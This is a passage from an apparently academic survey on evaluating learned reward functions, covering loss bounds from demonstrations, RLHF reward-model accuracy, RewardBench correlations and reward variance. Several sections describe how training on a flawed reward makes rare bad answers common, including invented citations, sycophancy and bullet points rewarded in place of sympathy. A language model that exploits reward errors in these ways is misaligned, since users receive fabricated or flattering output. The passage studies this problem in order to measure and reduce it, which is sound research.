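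In the three-exit example, the expert's feature totals are (1, 0, 0), and those of the robot with reward N are (0, 1, 0). The distance between them is √2, or about 1.41, and the largest single difference is 1. Dividing the true weights by 18 makes them add up to 1 and reduces N's loss from 2 to 0.11. Both 1.41 and 1 are therefore correct upper limits on the loss, but they are about ten times too high. This is because they must also hold for reward weights of (1, 0, 0), under which only exit A is worth anything and the robot would lose 1.

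An engineer usually has to estimate the expert's totals by averaging over recorded trajectories, and a reliable estimate can require many trajectories. The limit also compares the robot with the expert rather than with the best policy.

### Sampling plausible rewards

Many of the rewards that the first limit allows for are very unlikely, given what the expert did. Brown and Niekum therefore consider only rewards that are plausible in the light of the demonstrations. Their method has four steps:

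1. Draw a large number of weight vectors from the Bayesian distribution over rewards that Ramachandran and Amir proposed. It assumes a Boltzmann expert, with a constant c in the role of β to set how far the learner trusts the expert. The absolute weights must add up to 1, which fixes the scale of the losses.
2. For each sampled reward, find the best policy and calculate how much the policy under test falls short of it.
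3. Sort these losses from smallest to largest.
4. Report a high quantile, such as the loss that 95 percent of the sampled rewards do not exceed. In finance this is called the value at risk.

The last step corrects for the limited number of samples. With 1,000 samples, the simple estimate of the 95 percent quantile is the 950th smallest loss. Brown and Niekum's formula uses the 961st, which is at least as large as the true quantile with 95 percent confidence. The formula assumes that the samples are independent, but the random walk that generates them usually makes consecutive samples similar.

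The test used 200 random 9 × 9 grids, each with a randomly chosen true reward. Every cell had one of eight features, moves went in the intended direction 70 percent of the time, and γ was 0.9. The policy under test came from one of Abbeel and Ng's algorithms. With one demonstration, the 95 percent limit exceeded the true loss by 0.94 on average. This excess fell to 0.25 with five demonstrations and 0.13 with nine. The limit was at or above the true loss in 98 percent of cases.

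The best earlier guarantee for the same algorithm limited the loss to 142.59 with one demonstration and 47.53 with nine. Neither limit is informative, because rewards on these grids differ by at most 1 and so no policy can lose more than 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Brown and Niekum calculate that lowering the limit to 0.94 would take 23,146 demonstrations.

A second test had no numerical true reward. Brown and Niekum recorded 100 steps of a simulated driver who avoided collisions and stayed on the road but changed lanes at random. They then calculated both limits for three policies, averaging the results over 20 runs.

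| Policy | Collisions | Limit from feature totals | 95% limit from sampled rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The limit calculated from feature totals is highest for the safest policy because the car is always in some lane but collides only occasionally, so a preference for the right lane changes the totals more than hitting cars does. Sampling ranks the three policies correctly because the driver's choices make some rewards implausible. For example, a reward that depends only on lanes is implausible because the driver kept steering around other cars.

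The limit can also help in choosing a policy. In another small task, a single demonstration showed that red cells were worse than white ones but not by how much. The policy for the most likely reward crossed some red cells. Brown and Niekum then changed that policy one action at a time, always choosing the change that most reduced the 99 percent limit, and ended with a policy that avoided red cells. The method takes a lot of computation because it solves a planning problem for every reward it samples.

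### Wrong features and wrong experts

Both limits assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features. Suppose the expert in the three-exit example always shuts the door after leaving by exit A, but the features record only which exit the agent takes. A robot that leaves by A and leaves the door open has the same feature totals as the expert, so the first limit is zero. The second is also close to zero if the demonstrations clearly favour A, because none of the sampled rewards can depend on whether the door is shut. The true loss, however, is the value of a closed door under the true reward. More demonstrations do not help. Brown and Niekum's grids do not test for this problem, because the true rewards there use the same features as the sampled ones.

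Sampling also relies on a model of the expert. Brown and Niekum repeated the grid test with an expert who took a random action 20 percent of the time. With c above 1 and up to 10, the limits were nearly always high enough. With c = 50, the method often underestimated the true loss because it treated the expert's random actions as deliberate choices. Earlier researchers had used values between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrations.

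If the expert makes a consistent mistake, no value of c is safe. When the expert has never noticed exit A, for example, each new demonstration lowers the limit towards zero for a robot that leaves by B, but the robot still loses 2.

### Accuracy on comparisons

Companies that train language models rarely learn a reward from demonstrations of optimal behaviour. They show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a reward model, usually a neural network, to give the preferred answer a higher score. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

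$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

When nobody can write down the true reward, the usual test of a reward model is its accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred in comparisons held out of training. Accuracy is easy to measure and does not depend on the scale of the scores.

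It shares the main weakness of counting matching actions, which is that every mistake counts the same. F and N each rank one of the three pairs of exits wrongly, so both have an accuracy of 67 percent, although only N's mistake reduces the true reward the robot earns. Accuracy also depends on which comparisons are in the test set. If it contains only those with exit C, N's accuracy rises to 100 percent and F's falls to 50 percent.

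### Rare answers

A reward model can be almost perfect on typical answers and still cause a bad result, because training changes which answers are typical. In a constructed example from *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026), a language model usually gives a good answer, with a true reward of 0, but occasionally gives a bad one, with a true reward of −1. The learned reward is correct for good answers but scores bad ones too highly.

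Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad, perhaps because it cites a source that does not exist, and the learned reward gives it +1 instead of the true −1. The mean squared error over the model's answers is 0.001 × 2² = 0.004. Among 1,000 random pairs of answers, only about two would pair a good answer with a bad one and so reveal the mistake.

Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. This is the exact solution when training maximises the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. A larger β means a weaker penalty, so training favours high-scoring answers more strongly.

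| β | Share of bad answers after training |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 96% |

With the true reward and β = 10, bad answers would almost disappear.

They also prove a general limit on the damage. Write J for the expected true reward minus the penalty, π_R for the model trained on the true reward, π_R̂ for the model trained on the learned reward, and ρ for the distribution of the answers that people check. Then

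$$J(\pi_R) - J(\pi_{\hat R}) \;\leq\; \frac{\beta}{2}\; C\; \mathrm{Var}_{\rho}\big(R - \hat R\big)$$

The variance measures how much the error in the learned reward varies over the checked answers, so a constant error does not increase it. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio of an answer's probability under a trained model to its probability under ρ, taken over all answers and over the models trained on every possible mixture of the true and learned rewards. The theorem requires a finite set of possible answers, training that reaches the exact solution, and a ρ that gives nonzero probability to every answer the original model can write.

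In the example with β = 10, checking ordinary answers from the original model gives a variance of 0.004. But bad answers become 957 times as common after training, so C is 957 and the limit on the loss is about 19. The actual loss, including the penalty, is 1.6, so the limit is loose, but it shows why a small error on typical answers guarantees little when training makes rare answers common. K plays a similar role in EPIC's bound.

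This suggests checking different answers. Dandapanthula and colleagues sample from a distribution they call the envelope, which gives more weight to any answer that training could make common under some plausible reward. Suppose there are 100 different bad answers, which together make up one in 1,000, and that checking an answer corrects the learned reward for that answer only. With β = 10, their theorem implies that even after people check 71,000 ordinary answers, the trained model will very probably still give a bad answer at least 73 percent of the time. Checking about 1,500 answers from the envelope is enough to find and correct all 100 with 95 percent probability. The gap is probably smaller in practice, since correcting the learned reward for one invented citation would usually improve it for others too.

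The envelope depends on the assumption that the true reward is not too far from the learned one, and Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that this typically can't be verified. In their experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), correcting the reward with envelope samples reduced the harm, while correcting it with the original model's answers did not.

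*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that errors on improbable answers are benign for a fixed amount of training. It studies policy gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust a model to make high-scoring answers more likely. An answer's influence on each adjustment is proportional to its current probability, so a rare answer has little effect at first. This result is compatible with the earlier one, despite appearing to contradict it, because the probability that counts as negligible shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. In the table above, too, bad answers are still rare at β = 1.

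### Choosing the best of several answers

Benchmarks for reward models report accuracy on large collections of comparisons, and developers use the scores to choose which reward model to train with. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and three other areas. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing gives 25 percent.

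They first tested whether the scores predict success at best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. For each of 113 reward models, they took the highest-scoring of 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests of mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and other skills. Performance on these tests, which stood in for the true reward, had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark score.

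Best-of-N sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of N answers, optimizes a reward only mildly. The language model does not change, so the reward model keeps scoring the same kinds of answers. If one answer in 1,000 is bad but outscores all the others, best-of-16 will pick a bad answer only about 1.6 percent of the time. The size of its lead doesn't affect the choice.

### Training on the reward

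Reinforcement learning is a harder test. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 of the reward models and measured its average score on nine tasks. The original model scored 54.1, and a version trained directly on the preference data, without a separate reward model, scored 60.3. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to produce worse language models, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced language models with similar average scores, close to 60.3.

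Even some of the top reward models failed when they came from a different line of models than the language model they were training. The problem was milder when their training prompts came from a different collection. Malik and colleagues report the best version saved during each training run, over several settings. An engineer without task scores would not know which version to keep, so these results are somewhat optimistic.

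An earlier paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that among the top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench were negatively correlated with results after RLHF. Four later studies also compared accuracy with results. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used six reward models, and Shang and colleagues used 13 to train each of four language models. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied a handful of reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences.

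| Study | Stand-in for the true reward | Correlation of accuracy with the result of training |
|---|---|---|
| Razin and colleagues | Another reward model, ArmoRM | −0.28 |
| Shang and colleagues | ArmoRM | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |
| Lai and colleagues | Average score on eight public benchmarks | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Ranking in downstream evaluations | 0.37 |

The first and third rows use ordinary correlations, and the other two use rank correlations. The correlation for Razin and colleagues uses accuracy on the language model's own answers; with accuracy on answers from a standard dataset, it was −0.51. One of their six reward models was designed to be perfectly accurate but poor for training, which lowers both correlations. *Personalized RewardBench* also reports a correlation of 0.26 for best-of-N sampling, far below the 0.87 of Malik and colleagues. Its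 coefficients are consistent with a ranking of six reward models, and with so few models, a correlation of 0.37 could easily be chance. None of these numbers is precise, but together they give little support for choosing a reward model by accuracy alone.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Razin and colleagues offer one explanation. Policy gradient methods learn from differences between the scores of answers that the language model writes. A reward model can have perfect accuracy, ranking every answer correctly, but give nearly equal scores to all the likely answers and widely different scores only to answers that almost never occur. The language model then gets very little signal from training on those scores.

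Reward variance is the variance of the scores given to the language model's own answers to a prompt. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is provably at least proportional to this variance to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time becomes ten times as long.

A test of the theory compared five reward models trained on different mixtures of data with a sixth built from ArmoRM, which stood in for the true reward. The sixth ranked all answers as ArmoRM did but put the scores closer together, so its accuracy was 100 percent and its reward variance was 0.11. The other five had accuracies of 59 to 66 percent on the language model's own answers and variances of 0.31 to 0.63. Training with the sixth raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate models. After one pass through the data, the increase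 in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance alone and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy.

In the first few passes, one of the less accurate reward models did better than ArmoRM, whose variance was 0.26. That advantage disappeared with longer training, as the true reward levelled off sooner under a learned reward and sometimes fell. Accuracy therefore still matters, and it matters more the longer training continues. Reward variance also depends on the language model. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four published reward models, the best reward model was not the same for all of them.

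Shang and colleagues show that some errors in the learned reward speed up training. In one of their simulations, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. If the mediocre answer is much more common at first, training on the true reward makes the language model give it nearly every time, and the model takes a very long time to switch to the best answer. If the learned reward wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the model learns to give the best answer without first settling on the mediocre one. Shang and colleagues designed a version of accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking when the worse answer scores below the language model's current average, since training will not favour that answer anyway. This version usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with those results also stayed below 0.4.

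Lai and colleagues trained a language model with each of two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. The language model kept improving when trained with Qwen3-14B, but when trained with RRM-32B, its scores on the public benchmarks collapsed while the learned reward kept rising. They attribute this to a reward model choosing the right answers for the wrong reasons. In their example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because that reply has bullet points. A language model trained on such a reward may learn to write bullet points rather than sympathetic replies.

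When Lai and colleagues counted a reward model's choice as correct only if its stated reason also matched a reference reason, the correlation between accuracy and the result of training rose to between 0.92 and 0.96. This is promising, but it comes from very few reward models, some of which they had trained to give matching reasons. The model Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference reasons and judged the matches.

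All these studies are formative evaluations in Arora and Doshi's sense, since each needs something to serve as the true reward. That choice affects what they can detect. Public benchmarks can check a mathematical answer, but they cover only part of what people want from a language model. ArmoRM can score any answer, but it is itself a learned reward. If it overvalued long answers, for example, a reward model with the same fault would appear good. Shang and colleagues partly address this by repeating their experiment with a different reward model as the stand-in, and again with a GPT model as the judge. They found similar trends, but none of these tests would reveal a fault that all three judges share.
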